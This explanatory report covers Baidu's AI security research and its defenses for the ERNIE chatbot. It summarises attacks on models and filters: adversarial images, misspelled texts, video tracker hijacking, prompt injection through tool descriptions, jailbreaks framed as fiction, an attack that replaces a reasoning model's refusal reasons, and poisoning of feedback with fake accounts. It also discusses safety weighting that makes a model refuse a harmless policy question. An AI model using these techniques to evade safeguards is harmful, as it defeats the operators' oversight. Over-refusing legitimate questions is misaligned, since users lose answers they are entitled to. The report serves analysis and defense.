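The researchers sent the altered pictures to Google's cloud service, which they had not queried before. They used 100 images for each task and treated Google's answers for the unaltered pictures as correct. The pornography filter caught 35% of the altered pictures, or 31% when the researchers used a different public network to make them. It caught 57% to 62% with two earlier transfer attacks. Google's text reader recognized only 4.1% of the words under the same version of the attack that produced the 35% result. The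 margin of error on the 35% is about nine percentage points, too small to explain the drop.

Other X-Lab work on pornography filters is harder to assess. Baidu lists a 2019 conference talk about attacking such a service. In his abstract for the 2020 talk, Hao promises a similar attack but gives no success rate, and the slides report figures only for cats.

Researchers outside Baidu tested its filter in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019). One of their attacks gradually restores the pixels of the original picture, and they counted only results in which more than 80% of the pixels had their original values. On pornographic images, this attack succeeded 80% of the time against Microsoft's Azure and 78% against Google, but only about 40% against Baidu and Alibaba. Another attack succeeded 34% of the time against Baidu and 19% against Alibaba.

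Baidu's filter was therefore harder to fool than the American ones, though it still failed about two times in five. In the best case for the attacker, only 84 pixels differed from the original. These rates don't show why Baidu's filter did better, since a filter that blocks more pictures overall, including harmless ones, is also harder to get past.

### Misspelled film reviews

In *FastWordBug*, Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020) attacked programs that sort news by subject or judge whether a film review is positive. The attacker can send texts and see only the label and the program's confidence in it.

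Earlier attacks found the important words by removing each one in turn and checking how far the model's confidence fell, which takes a query for every word. FastWordBug needs fewer queries because it chooses words by their part of speech. The researchers first used 200 separate texts to find which parts of speech the most influential words tend to be. For a new text, the program queries the model to rank the sentences, then picks out words of those types without further queries. It misspells each word in four ways, by swapping two letters, replacing one, deleting one or adding one, and keeps the version that lowers the model's confidence most. The misspelling works because the model has no entry for a word like "durnig" and so loses the information in "during".

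| Texts | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text-CNN | 87% | 13% | 232 |
| Film reviews | Word-LSTM | 78% | 21% | 273 |
| News | Text-CNN | 87% | 36% | 62 |
| News | Word-LSTM | 88% | 31.5% | 57 |

Each result comes from 200 texts, with at most 10% of the words misspelled in the reviews and 15% in the news items. On reviews, two earlier methods needed at least twice as many queries and did less damage.

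The paper also says that the altered texts transfer successfully between models, but its figures hardly support this, so an attacker would mostly have to work on the target model itself. Reviews altered to fool Text-CNN lowered Word-LSTM's accuracy from 78% to 64.5%, and reviews altered to fool Word-LSTM lowered Text-CNN's accuracy only from 87% to 83.5%.

The researchers give only one example each for two commercial services, Aylien and ParallelDots, and no success rates. Dropping letters from "not", "but", "nor" and "bad" changed Aylien's classification of a review from 61% negative to 68% positive.

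A spelling checker placed before the model would probably undo many of these changes. The experiments also used only English, but most of what Baidu has to filter is Chinese. Chinese writing has no letters to swap, so an attacker would have to make other changes, such as replacing a character with one that sounds the same.

### Paper, cloth and bad light

*Perception Deception*, which Zhong, Jia and colleagues presented at Black Hat Europe in December 2018, showed how to fool an object detector with a printed patch. They altered the object rather than the camera's video stream, which they considered more practical. Their target was YOLOv3, an open-source detector whose workings they knew completely. They wanted it either to report an object that was not there or to miss one that was, such as a stop sign.

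A pattern that works as a digital file can fail in the street for several reasons, and the researchers had an answer to most of them:

- **Color:** A printer cannot reproduce every color on a screen, and the camera distorts colors again. The search for a pattern therefore penalizes colors that the printer cannot produce.
- **Position:** Nobody can place a patch with perfect accuracy, so the program shifts and tilts it at random during the search. The final pattern has to work in many positions.
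- **Distance and angle:** The same random changes help here. The researchers also penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which favors smoother patterns over fine detail that a distant camera would blur.
- **Light:** Their advice was to "get a stable environment", which is no help on a road.

The researchers concluded that physical attacks were possible "with careful setup". In their slides, they described the results as a proof of concept and gave no success rates. They included a disclaimer that the talk did not target any commercial driving system.

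The evidence for the "Stealth T-shirt" is similar. In the AdvBox paper, Goodman and colleagues published screenshots of two men side by side, with a piece of black paper standing in for part of the shirt. The detector finds only the man the black paper doesn't cover. Goodman and colleagues describe no test with a plain sheet of the same size, so covering part of the body may have been enough to fool the detector.

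Goodman and colleagues say that their pattern was smaller than those in earlier work and coped better with folding, distortion and rotation, but they support this with pictures and no measurements. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) gives some reason for caution. It tested printed patches against a YOLO detector and found that their effect depended notably on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. Most of these change within seconds as a person walks past a shop camera, and the camera may run software the shirt's designer has never seen.

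### Three frames of video

Even a patch that works may not affect a self-driving car, because the car does not rely on a single frame. A detector draws a box around each vehicle in every frame, and a tracker links the boxes into paths. The tracker estimates each vehicle's speed, predicts where its box should appear next and matches new boxes to these predictions.

This makes the system tolerant of brief errors. At 30 frames a second, with commonly recommended settings, the tracker starts following an object only after 6 frames of detections and drops it only after 60 frames without one. An attacker who wants to make a car disappear must fool the detector 60 times in a row. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, put the necessary success rate at over 98%, which no existing attack had reached. If anything, this is too low, because if each frame were an independent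 trial, a patch that worked 98.3% of the time would fool the detector 60 times in a row in only about 36% of attempts.

Jia and colleagues got around the problem with an attack they called "tracker hijacking". Their altered frame erases the real box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to the prediction for the tracker to match it to the same car, so the tracker calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real box comes back, but it is now too far from the predicted position to match. The tracker keeps following a car that isn't there for up to two seconds, and it takes 0.2 seconds to pick up the real car again.

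A parked car could seem to pull out into the road, causing an emergency stop, or a car ahead could seem to leave the lane. At 60 kilometers an hour, the car behind would travel about 3.3 meters in the 0.2 seconds before its tracker picked up the car ahead again.

The researchers took 100 random clips from a public collection of driving videos and chose 20 that suited these two situations. When they fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, the hijack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only erased the box. When they fooled it in only one frame, the hijack succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on how heavily the tracker weighted new detections.

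Jia and colleagues chose this type of tracker partly because Baidu's Apollo driving software matched boxes in the same way, but they tested their own version of the tracker rather than Apollo itself. They also did not test whether the phantom would survive "fusion", a stage that follows tracking in their diagram of a driving system, where a car can combine the camera's results with those of other sensors.

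All the tests were digital. The program computed a new pattern for each frame, while a printed patch stays the same as the car approaches. The near-100% rate also assumes that the attacker has already fooled the detector in all three frames. Jia and colleagues say their method "should still be effective" with printed patches if combined with existing techniques for color and viewing angle, but they left this for future work. *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (2023), by other researchers, took up the question and presented a hijacking attack on a tracker used in real driving systems. The paper was labeled as work in progress.

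By then, Baidu had lost most of its researchers on the study. The first version, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), gave Baidu addresses for four of its six authors. The final version gave one only for Zhenyu Zhong, and it listed Tao Wei, who had led X-Lab, at Peking University.

### Faces, real and swapped

The AdvBox paper also includes an attack on FaceNet, a face-recognition model that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Two lists that are close together should belong to the same person. Goodman and colleagues had full access to the model and adapted gradient-based attacks to work on the distance between lists. They show one altered photograph that FaceNet misidentified but give no success rate.

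The same team also worked on detecting fakes. DEF CON's *Face Swapping Video Detection with CNN* (2019) describes the team's concern about pornography and propaganda made by swapping one person's face for another's in a video. *How to Detect Fake Faces (Manipulated Images) Using CNNs* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small neural network was 99% accurate on swapped faces and 94% accurate on images that merge two faces. A second method, which fed FaceNet's output into a simpler classifier, was 94% and 76% accurate, respectively.

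*How to Detect Facial Manipulation Image Using CNN*, a slide deck by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, also shows commercial face-comparison services rating fakes as close matches. Microsoft's service gave similarity scores of 70.5% and 86%, and Amazon's gave 87.3% and 95.1%. These are single examples, and whether a fake would get through depends on the score a customer requires.

The talk's abstract gives neither the number of test images nor their source, so it is unclear how the detector would perform on fakes made with other software. Even 99% accuracy would produce many false alarms on a large platform. If one video in a thousand is fake and the detector is wrong about 1% of both real and fake videos, it would flag about ten genuine videos for every fake it caught.

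## What dangers does Baidu Security see in large models, and where does its list come from?

ERNIE Bot gave Baidu Security different problems from those of doctored photographs. Baidu Security's white paper on security for large models, *大模型安全解决方案白皮书*, covers these dangers in 12 pages, then describes Baidu's products and services for countering them in about 35. It dates from 24 August 2023, a week before Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the general public. A copy on a personal website has Baidu Security's web address on its pages.

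Baidu sorts the dangers into four groups. Private data can leak as it enters or leaves a model. Attackers can steal the model or tamper with it. The model can write something that Chinese rules forbid. People can also abuse the running service, for example by signing up with thousands of fake accounts. The list draws on the law, Baidu's long-running anti-fraud work and ordinary information security.

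### Leaked data and stolen models

Baidu names three ways private data can leak. An attacker can intercept it on the way to the model, the company running the model can look at it, or the model can memorize it and output it to someone else. Interception is one of the oldest problems in information security, while memorization is specific to machine learning.

Baidu warns that the company running a model could study people's tastes, habits and social contacts to target advertising at them, or pass the data to advertising firms. This is an odd warning for Baidu to give, since it runs such models itself. It also earned most of its money from advertising in 2023, so customers may well have had the same worry about Baidu.

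Baidu describes five ways to protect the data, at greater length than its remedies for anything else:

- **Federated learning:** Each organization trains the model on its own computers and sends only the results to a central server, which merges them. The original data never leaves.
- **Differential privacy:** The customer's software adds random noise to the data before sending it and corrects for the noise when the answer comes back. Baidu recommends this where speed matters more than accuracy, and says it protects data only "to a certain extent".
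- **Homomorphic encryption:** The server calculates with encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer, so it never sees the text. The calculations are so heavy that, by Baidu's account, researchers were still trying to make them fast enough for practical use.
- **Trusted execution:** The data is readable only inside a sealed area of the processor, which the machine's owner cannot look into. This is fast, but attackers may be able to work out secrets from side effects such as timing.
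- **Sandboxes:** People adapt a model inside a closed environment. They see a picture of the screen and can send in commands, but they cannot take the data or the model out.

Baidu released its trusted execution system, MesaTEE, as open-source code in 2019, before it had a chatbot to protect.

Baidu warns that outsiders could infer a model's training data from its answers, or reconstruct its design and weights by reverse engineering. It also warns that updates could introduce new faults, and that malicious users could send input containing program code, system commands, injection statements or file paths. This last warning is standard in website security and concerns attacks such as SQL injection on the software around the model. Baidu does not describe prompt injection, which is a different danger.

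Baidu mentions adversarial examples, X-Lab's old specialty, only a few times and offers no remedy for them. One sentence lists "adversarial training", which is a defense, as an attack, so whoever wrote it had probably not worked on AdvBox.

### Ten kinds of bad answer

Half of the white paper's chapter on risks is about content, and in that half Baidu names its legal source. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July. The Measures took effect on 15 August, nine days before the date on the white paper.

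The government cited four problems as its reasons for acting: false information, violations of people's rights over their personal data, data security, and bias. They appear in the official questions and answers on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*.

Article 4 requires a provider to uphold "core socialist values". Its model must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or divide the country, damages the national image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The article also bans violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information". The provider must prevent discrimination at every stage, from choosing training data to running the service, and must respect copyright and privacy. Article 9 makes it responsible for the content as if it were the publisher. If the provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and spreading the content,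 delete it, correct the model (for instance by retraining), and report the matter to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm.

These duties apply only to services for the public in mainland China. In *平衡与发展* (2023), the Han Kun lawyers 段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 金今 point out that the final version of the Measures, unlike the draft, expressly exempts research and internal use. A bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff is therefore exempt, although it still has confidential information to protect.

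All ten of Baidu's content problems have a counterpart in the Measures:

| Content problem | Closest rule in the Measures | Baidu's example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy | Respect privacy and personal data (Article 4) | Google's Smart Compose, Siri, Alexa |
| False or misleading content | No false and harmful information (Article 4) | Deepfake videos, forged evidence |
| Ethnic hatred and improper content | No promotion of ethnic hatred (Article 4) | None |
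| Bias and discrimination | Prevent discrimination (Article 4) | Google Duplex, a telephone assistant |
| Obscenity and pornography | No obscenity or pornography (Article 4) | DeepNude, an app that "undressed" people in photographs |
| Political and military matters | No subversion or harm to national security (Article 4) | None |
| Terror and violence | No terrorism, extremism or violence (Article 4) | NightCafe Studio, an image generator |
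| Copyright | Respect intellectual property (Articles 4 and 7) | An artist's complaint about Nvidia |
| Abuse and malicious use | Act against users who break the law (Article 14) | WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots for criminals |
| Responsibility and transparency | Be more transparent (Article 4); answer for content (Article 9) | A robot that makes a mistake |

Baidu's headings on ethnic hatred (民族仇恨) and obscenity (淫秽色情) use the same characters as Article 4. Its passage on bias is also close to the law. Article 4 lists eight grounds of discrimination: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. Baidu covers all of them, if race is counted as ethnicity, and adds sexual orientation.

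The entry on politics describes the danger as "serious errors" about national leaders, the political system, the law and political events, and attributes them to contaminated training data or to users who mislead the model. It leaves out accurate but forbidden answers, like the one about June 1989, which Baidu can't prevent by making the model better informed.

None of the examples in the table is a failure of ERNIE, and most of the products are foreign. Baidu writes that Google Duplex sounded submissive when it imitated a woman and more confident when it imitated a man, but cites no source.

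Baidu also used the April draft. It writes that its test categories for large models follow the draft, and it bases its content filters on rules that it cites by the draft's title, which lacks the word "Interim". Baidu probably began this work before it knew the final text.

### Fake accounts and copied answers

Baidu's list of risks to a running service draws much more on its experience with fraud. It starts with abuse that happens before anyone asks the model a question. Fraudsters can register accounts in bulk or steal existing ones, for instance by trying passwords leaked from another site. They can also collect sign-up benefits many times over, which Chinese internet slang calls "pulling wool" (薅羊毛). False applications waste reviewers' time.

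Baidu writes that when it let people across China apply for a trial of ERNIE Bot, it received many new sign-ups within a short time, some of them from accounts that broke the rules. It does not say how many accounts broke the rules or how it recognized them. This is the only incident in the chapter on risks that involves Baidu's own chatbot. Baidu compares it with OpenAI's large-scale blocking of ChatGPT accounts, which began in April 2023.

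Once they have accounts, operators can flood the service with junk questions, get around limits on how often each user may ask, or use up computing power that others need. They can also have bots ask questions in bulk and copy the answers, which a competitor could use to train its own model.

Baidu's example of such copying doesn't quite fit, because Baidu describes a dispute over data taken for AI products, not answers copied from a chatbot. A Beijing company had sued a well-known online school, its partner of many years, for scraping its data without permission. The case concerned a mathematics model called MathGPT and an AI assistant on a learning device. The Beijing company asked for an apology, the deletion of the data and one yuan in damages. Baidu calls this the first case of "AIGC scraping", meaning the scraping of AI-generated content.

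Poisoned feedback is a subtler form of abuse, which Baidu names without giving an example. Developers often use people's ratings of answers to improve a model, so someone with enough accounts can make it worse. Suppose 100 real users rate a bad answer and 20 of them approve of it. If 200 fake accounts then approve of it too, its approval rises from 20% to 73%.

The defense is Baidu's risk-control service, Haotianjing (昊天镜), which can limit the number of requests and recognize suspicious devices. The description still has traces of another business, since Baidu includes faking orders (刷单) among the things bots might do to a large model. That trick comes from online shopping and makes little sense in a chatbot.

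Baidu similarly classes users' prompts as "user-generated content", like comments on a forum, and wants to check them for pornography, gambling, drugs, politics, terrorism, explosives, vulgarity and insults. It built its content filters partly on the kind of word lists and classifiers that a company already has for these subjects after years of moderating posts.

But the effect of a prompt, unlike that of a post, depends on how the model responds. The burglar's lesson from a novel contains no forbidden word, so a filter made for forum posts might let it through. Baidu does recognize that users can lead a model into giving forbidden answers, and offers to rewrite such prompts.

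### An international list beside the Chinese one

A later set of slides, Gao Lei's *LLM应用安全探索*, takes a broader view of attacks. Gao spoke for the blue team, Baidu's in-house attackers. The slides are undated, but they reproduce the 2025 edition of a list from OWASP, an international volunteer organization for software security. OWASP released that edition in November 2024, so the slides were made then or later.

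Gao puts two groups of problems side by side. One is content compliance, which includes forbidden prompts, illegal answers, bias, privacy and extremism. The other is OWASP's ten main risks for applications built on language models:

1. Prompt injection
2. Disclosure of sensitive information
3. Weak points in the supply chain, such as a compromised component
4. Poisoned data or models
5. Improper handling of a model's output
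6. Excessive agency, or more powers than the model needs for its task
7. Leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions
8. Weaknesses in the databases of text that a model searches
9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption of computing power

A Chinese provider has to deal with both groups of dangers. They overlap on privacy and false information, but political speech appears only in the compliance group, and a model with too many powers appears only in OWASP's list.

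Gao also criticizes the usual tests because they mostly cover content compliance and examine only the language model, not the system connected to it. That system can have faults even if the model never writes a forbidden sentence. For example, an attacker could share a conversation containing code that steals the login credentials of anyone who opens the conversation. In a second attack, the attacker uses a model that has access to tools that run commands to get into the provider's internal network. A third attack retrieves another user's data. The slides present all three as demonstrations but do not name the services.

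These are old website attacks carried out through a language model. They work because other software accepts the model's output without enough checks or because the developer gave the model the wrong permissions. Baidu had already warned about injected code and commands in 2023, but it did not explain how the model itself could deliver them.

Baidu also contributed to China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper by twelve organizations, including Huawei and the security companies 360 and QiAnXin. Its risk chapter covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a tool that an agent uses.

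The chapter also describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning. The attacker sends a dangerous request, and the model refuses and explains why. The attacker then replaces the reasons for refusal with a statement that the request complies with the rules, so that the model misjudges the request. Baidu's 2023 white paper describes no comparable attack. By 2025 Baidu was also selling protection for models on phones, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu’s Large‑Model Security Guard Won Vivo’s Top Security Partner Award* (2025).

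### Would another company have made the same list?

Baidu presents its solution as the product of more than twenty years of security work, nearly as long as the company has existed. But perhaps any Chinese company would have listed the same dangers, because they all face the same laws and serve the same customers. The best way to check is to compare Baidu's list with those of companies with different histories, although the available documents allow only a rough comparison.

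Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, published *生成式AI安全白皮书* in 2025. The white paper's chapter on risks covers regulatory compliance first, then data privacy, then the security of generative AI. This order fits the view that regulation produces the list. However, ByteDance has also moderated large platforms for years, which is the most relevant similarity between its past and Baidu's.

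360's *大模型安全漏洞报告* begins its account of the model with poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial attacks. This may reflect the history of the company, which became known for antivirus software, but one would expect any report on vulnerabilities to put technical faults first.

SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, and CAICT, a government research institute, published *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023 年）* in 2023. Its preface lists dangers similar to Baidu's: security holes, privacy leaks, exposure to attack, bias, and infringement and abuse. Because Baidu was one of the report's main contributors, the similarity is weak evidence that companies reach the same conclusions separately.

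Customer demand reinforces the regulators' influence. In a 2025 survey of Chinese companies that sell protection for large models, the security consultancy 数世咨询 found that compliance was the main driver of demand. It expected business needs to become a second driver as models grew more reliable and data more valuable. The sellers it surveyed know what their customers pay for, but they also have an interest in describing a growing market.

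The dangers Baidu lists for the running service are the best evidence that its past influenced the list. The risk chapter of the 2025 white paper by China Unicom and its partners mentions floods of requests and people who use up computing power. It doesn't mention bulk registration for chatbots, copied answers or poisoned feedback, even though Baidu was a co-author. A telecom company led the work, which may explain the omissions.

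Even so, any popular service with free accounts attracts fake ones, and OpenAI had to block them too, so Baidu could have noticed the problem without a history of fighting fraud. That history better explains how much attention Baidu gives fake accounts and why its remedy still refers to fake orders.

Baidu's past experience with harmful content is hard to separate from regulation. Chinese rules on internet services have banned subversion, ethnic hatred, obscenity and terror since 2000, the year Baidu was founded, and Baidu learned to filter these subjects because the law required it. The 2023 Measures extended much the same bans to text that a company's own model writes.

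Two items suggest more clearly that the Measures influenced the list more than Baidu's own research did. Baidu includes responsibility and transparency among its content problems, although the white paper offers no product that would make a model's decisions easier to understand. It probably includes them because the Measures call for transparency. Baidu's researchers had years of experience with adversarial examples, but the Measures do not mention them, and the white paper makes only those few remarks about them.

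## How does Baidu keep ERNIE from giving forbidden answers?

Baidu's white paper of August 2023 lists five safeguards, which the company calls "lines of defense" (防线): filtering the training data, intervening in sensitive questions, classifying prompts, training the model to prefer safe answers, and filtering what the model writes. The first and fourth shape the model before anyone uses it, and the other three act while a user is waiting for a reply.

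ERNIE itself may not run behind all five lines of defense. The document advertises a product, and Baidu states in its copyright notice that nothing in the document is a guarantee or a promise. However, Baidu writes that the product draws on its experience of securing ERNIE. It also describes a separate set of filters for companies with their own models, which suggests that the five lines are roughly what it uses to protect ERNIE. Baidu gives no error rates for any of the five, so outsiders can only infer what each one misses from its design.

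This section follows two invented prompts through each stage of Baidu's defenses. In the first, a student asks, "Was the one-child policy a mistake?" The question is harmless, but it calls for a judgment on a government policy. In the second, a user writes, "Write a letter threatening to burn down my neighbor's house." The outcomes at each stage are illustrations based on Baidu's description, not records of how ERNIE behaved.

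### Cleaning the training data

Baidu first filters the text that ERNIE learns from. It uses a classifier built on ERNIE and trained on the many labeled examples that Baidu had collected in its content-moderation business. It also uses a list of sensitive words to catch swearing and other unsuitable words. Baidu can update this list quickly, whereas updating the classifier requires new examples and more training. The filter also deletes text that may contain personal information.

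Baidu calls the classifier a "recall model" (召回模型). Recall is the share of harmful texts that a filter finds, and a filter tuned for high recall usually throws out many harmless texts too. A developer with billions of pages to choose from can accept that loss, unless the discarded texts are all on one subject. If the filter removes most frank writing about drugs, for example, the model will also learn less about treating an overdose.

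Filtering could also skew the answer to the student's question. If the filter removed critical essays about the one-child policy, the model learned mostly from approving ones, and its answer would be one-sided even with every other safeguard switched off. Filtering hardly affects the model's ability to write the threatening letter, because the model can learn threats from crime novels and court reports, and the form of a letter from millions of harmless examples.

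China has since made its requirements for training data more detailed. The national standard on the subject, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recommends procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of the data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET's translators think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

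### Prepared answers to red-line questions

The second line is a system that acts before the model answers. One of its functions, "red-line must-answer" (红线必答), handles common red-line questions, which are politically sensitive questions that have an approved answer. It makes sure that the reply complies with the rules and upholds "core socialist values". Baidu does not explain who writes the approved answers or how many there are.

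The word "must" indicates that Baidu wants these questions answered, even though a refusal would also avoid a forbidden statement. A fixed text has the advantage that somebody can check every word beforehand.

The other function uses keyword rules to divert any question that contains a listed word, for instance to a standard reply. Customers can write their own rules. Matching words is fast and predictable, but it ignores meaning, so a rule about the one-child policy would treat a request for birth statistics from 1990 the same way as a call to protest. A user may also avoid a rule by swapping in a character that sounds the same, until someone adds the new spelling.

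The student's question probably stops at this stage. If it is in the collection, the student receives the prepared text, and the model contributes little or nothing. But a question like "Would my grandparents have had more children if they had been allowed to?" contains no obvious keyword and may well reach the model.

The threatening letter is not a red-line question. Baidu could add "burn down" to the word list, but then the system would also divert people whose house had burned down and who ask what to tell the insurance company.

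### Sorting prompts by topic and intent

For the third line, Baidu uses another ERNIE-based classifier, which gives each prompt two labels. One is for the topic, such as politics, pornography or illegal activity. The other is for what Baidu calls the semantic category: malicious, aggressive, neutral or normal. Baidu describes the labels as "orthogonal", meaning that any topic can go with any intent. Some invented prompts show why this is useful:

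| Topic | Neutral or normal | Malicious or aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Was the one-child policy a mistake? | Write a leaflet calling for an attack on a government office. |
| Illegal activity | How do investigators recognize arson? | Write a letter threatening to burn down my neighbor's house. |
| Sex | At what age does puberty begin? | Make up a sexual rumor about my colleague. |

It would be hard to tell the two columns apart with a word list. As Baidu describes the three live checks, only the classifier takes the user's intent into account.

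The system can then use the labels to choose a template, rewrite the prompt so that an acceptable answer is more likely, and pass the new version to the model. Baidu's white paper doesn't include a full example, but the student's question might become "Describe the background and results of China's population policy in each period." The model would then answer a question the student had not asked. The threat might become a request for advice on settling a dispute with a neighbor, and the reply could be more useful than a bare refusal.

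A drawback of rewriting prompts is that users may not know it has happened, since Baidu doesn't mention notifying them. People notice a refusal and can look elsewhere, but a user whose prompt was rewritten may just conclude that the chatbot is vague.

The classifier can also misjudge intent. A request for a novel in which a burglar teaches an apprentice looks like normal interest in fiction, even when the user wants burglary instructions. Baidu lists metaphor and irony among the things automatic checks handle poorly. For example, a program that interprets text literally would classify "What a wonderful policy, I always dreamed of growing up without a sister" as praise.

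### Training the model to prefer safe answers

The fourth line changes the model itself. After the main training, Baidu fine-tunes it on instructions and answers that have passed a safety review. It then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score. The usual formula is

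$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the score. If answer A gets 2 points and answer B gets 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Baidu gives no formula of its own, but it offers ready-made reward models for several "dimensions" and states that the aim is a model both safe and useful. Somebody has to decide how much each of these counts. Suppose one reward model scores usefulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1, and the developer adds up the results:

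| Possible reply | Usefulness | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, safety counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer about the one-child policy | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Refusal to discuss the policy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| The threatening letter | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refusal to write the letter | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

With equal weights, the model learns to answer the student and refuse to write the threatening letter. Doubling the weight on safety makes it refuse both requests. Since it already refused the letter, the only change is that the student no longer gets an answer.

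Fine-tuning can help with questions that nobody anticipated, because the model applies what it has learned to similar cases. But it only makes forbidden answers less likely, and a jailbreak is an attempt to find a prompt that still produces one. Fine-tuning is also slower to update than a word list or a prepared answer. If an official falls from favor, Baidu can change those the same day, but the model will behave as before until Baidu retrains it.

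### Checking the finished text

The last defense is a filter on ERNIE's output. Baidu checks the answer against a dictionary of high-risk words from its risk-control business, removes the harmful ones, and rewrites the rest into the final reply.

This can catch a bad answer regardless of how the user obtained it, so it gives some protection against jailbreaks that got past the classifier. But a dictionary only matches words, so it can miss a clear threat made of innocent ones. If the model did write to the neighbor, for example, the letter might read, "Old wooden houses like yours go up so quickly, and you sleep so soundly."

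An honest answer about the one-child policy might mention forced abortions, and the filter might remove the phrase. If the rewriting works well, the sentence will still read smoothly, and a student reading it won't know that anything was removed.

### What strictness costs

Baidu warns that intervening too strictly can greatly suppress the model's creativity, while intervening too loosely can let harmful content through. It says finding the right level demands a lot of the customer, so it supplies preset rules that it calls relatively cautious. It claims these rules preserve both safety and creativity but gives no figures. Only outside tests can show how Baidu has balanced the two in ERNIE.

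Having several lines of defense also helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each of the three live checks misses 20% of forbidden requests. With unrelated mistakes, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But word lists appear in Baidu's first, second and fifth lines, the classifiers in the first and third are both based on ERNIE, and much of the material comes from the same moderation business. A trick that gets past one check is therefore more likely to get past the next, and the share that gets past all three could be much closer to 20%.

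False alarms add up across checks. If three checks each wrongly interfere with a different 1% of harmless questions, 3% of harmless questions get a worse answer.

Human reviewers could correct some of these mistakes. Baidu writes that automatic tools still produce false alarms and misses, and that complicated cases need human judgment. A moderator can review a forum post before it appears, but a chatbot's user expects a reply within seconds. So people have to do most of the judging in advance, by labeling examples and writing rules and answers. That works best for questions people anticipated, which helps explain why prepared answers are so important to Baidu.

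Baidu notes that standards also differ between industries, which makes it difficult to use one set of rules for everyone. For example, a medical chatbot needs to discuss drugs and naked bodies, while a bank's chatbot rarely does.

### What programmers get back from ERNIE

The best public evidence of filters on ERNIE itself comes from the instructions for programmers who connect their own apps to Baidu's cloud. Baidu's *对话Chat V2*, updated in April 2025, covers a range of models including ERNIE 3.5, ERNIE 4.0 and a preview of ERNIE 4.5. A reply can include a safety code:

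| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, or no code | Safe |
| 1 | Low risk; the conversation may continue |
| 2 | The conversation may not continue, but the app may show the text |
| 3 | The conversation may not continue, and the app may not show the text |
| 4 | The app should withdraw the text from the screen |

The codes have these meanings only when the answer arrives in one piece. Many chatbots show an answer bit by bit as the model writes it. In that mode, any code means only that a safety check was triggered, and the user may already have read half the answer by then.

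Another field gives the turn of the conversation that contained the sensitive material. Programmers need this because the app resends the earlier conversation with each new question, including any forbidden message, even after the user has changed the subject.

Another field gives the reason an answer ended. The value "content_filter" means the system cut the answer off, substituted a stock reply, or replaced part of it with asterisks. Asterisks are cruder than the smooth rewriting promised in 2023, but they show the reader that something is missing.

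Baidu also filters models it did not develop. The same interface serves DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama 4, and the list of safety codes in the instructions includes no exception for them. Baidu's *OpenLLaMA-7B*, a page about an adapted Llama model, describes a similar signal. When a user's input is risky, Baidu advises closing the conversation and clearing its history. The page was updated in September 2025, but its sample replies are timestamped December 2023, so the filter may predate that update.

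These instructions confirm that Baidu checks both questions and answers and keeps stock replies ready. They contain no sign of the two-label classifier or of rewritten prompts, though Baidu could use either without it being visible in the reply. They also predate ERNIE 5.0, so they are weak evidence of how Baidu filters its newest models.

### Filters for other companies' models

A company that has already built its own model cannot easily retrain it from scratch on cleaner data. For these customers, Baidu's white paper describes a smaller set of services that mostly operate outside the model.

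The first service reviews prompts. It checks them for several kinds of forbidden content, rewrites those meant to draw out a forbidden answer, and adds a warning that the prompt is "toxic". The second is a red-line knowledge base covering national leaders, the political system and opinions on government policy. Customers can use it when fine-tuning their model and when running it. Baidu gives no details, but the entries could serve as training examples, or the system could look up the right one when a question comes in. The third service reviews the model's output, including text, images and other media. It checks for illegal material, bias, infringement of other people's rights, and content that violates accepted values.

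Baidu promises that answers based on the knowledge base will be objective, accurate, comprehensive and "politically neutral". But its intervention system is supposed to uphold core socialist values, which is a different aim. A neutral answer on the one-child policy, for example, would include the critics' case as well as the government's. Baidu probably uses "neutral" to mean that the authorities would find nothing to object to.

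These customers depend more on the filters. If their model was trained on poorly cleaned text, it will produce more bad answers for the last check to catch.

### Making repeated attempts harder

Besides the filters, Baidu uses its risk-control service, which monitors accounts and devices rather than text. It combines information on a user's behavior, device and network to check for unusual activity when people register, log in, ask questions or rate answers.

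Baidu presents this mainly as protection for accounts and computing power, but it should also make forbidden answers harder to get. Finding a jailbreak usually takes trial and error, and a person with a thousand fake accounts can keep trying almost indefinitely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 10 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give a 63% chance.

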